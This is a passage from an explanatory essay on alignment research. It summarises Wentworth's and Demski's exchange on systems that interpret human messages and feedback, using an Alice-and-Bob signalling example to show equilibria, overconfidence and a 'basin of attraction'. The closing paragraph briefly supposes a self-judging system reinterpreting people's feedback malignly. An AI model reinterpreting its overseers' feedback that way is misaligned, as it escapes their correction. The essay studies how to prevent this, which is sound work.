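which keeps an object only if $M$ would have been Alice's best way to convey it. Here he reaches the intended reading after one round, and further rounds change nothing.

Wentworth notes that many readings can stop changing, and such a reading isn't necessarily a good one. For example, Bob might take both "round" and "red" to mean the circle, and "not a pipe" to mean either of the other two objects. Alice would then have no better way to indicate the triangle than "not a pipe", which confirms Bob's reading. This is a partial pooling equilibrium. If the messages had no literal meaning, every message would be equally good for every object, and Bob would never learn anything.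 Assuming that Alice wants to be understood therefore helps Bob only if the messages have some initial meaning.

It can also make Bob too confident. If Alice doesn't reason this way and just picks a true statement at random, "red" means the triangle only 60% of the time, but Bob is certain it does. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed to research in which taking people literally was more robust, presumably because it doesn't rule out things they sometimes do. Wentworth addressed the problem by replacing the ideal Alice with a rough model of how people choose their words.

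### A basin of attraction

Wentworth wrote that his idea "solves basically none of the core problems of alignment", but it offers a *basin of attraction*, a range of starting interpretations that all lead to the intended one. The designer only has to get the starting interpretation within that range, and the system's later reinterpretation corrects the remaining error.

The example with Alice and Bob shows what "close enough" can mean. Suppose Bob's first reading of "red" gives the triangle a probability of $p$ instead of one half, with the rest on the circle. If $p$ is above one third, "red" is still Alice's best message for the triangle, and Bob reaches the right reading in one round. If $p$ is below one third, "not a pipe" looks like the better message for the triangle, and Bob can't tell the triangle from the square even with more reasoning.

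Wentworth wanted to apply this to the whole system, which could treat even its own source code as a message from its programmers and correct a small bug by working out what they had meant to write. Demski agreed that a system should recognise feedback as an attempt to communicate, and said that his own proposal lacked this. But he didn't want to start there, because the system might never get beyond a built-in model of communication. He preferred to work out first how a system could learn at every level, and then teach it about communication.

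Demski conceded that treating the code as a message might let the system revise its model of communication too, but he thought this would be very difficult. Wentworth largely agreed. His strategy depends on the system moving beyond its first model, and he knew of essentially no theory showing that it would.

Demski's agenda also depends on a basin. In *Learning Normativity* he wrote that a system that can judge its own reasoning could reinterpret people's feedback malignly, so it has to start in a benign state, with simple generalisations that people can trust. A system that can revise everything needs this more than one with some fixed assumptions. Wentworth acknowledged this trade-off in the comments on his post. If every assumption is open to revision, a system that starts outside the basin has no fixed assumptions to fall back on.
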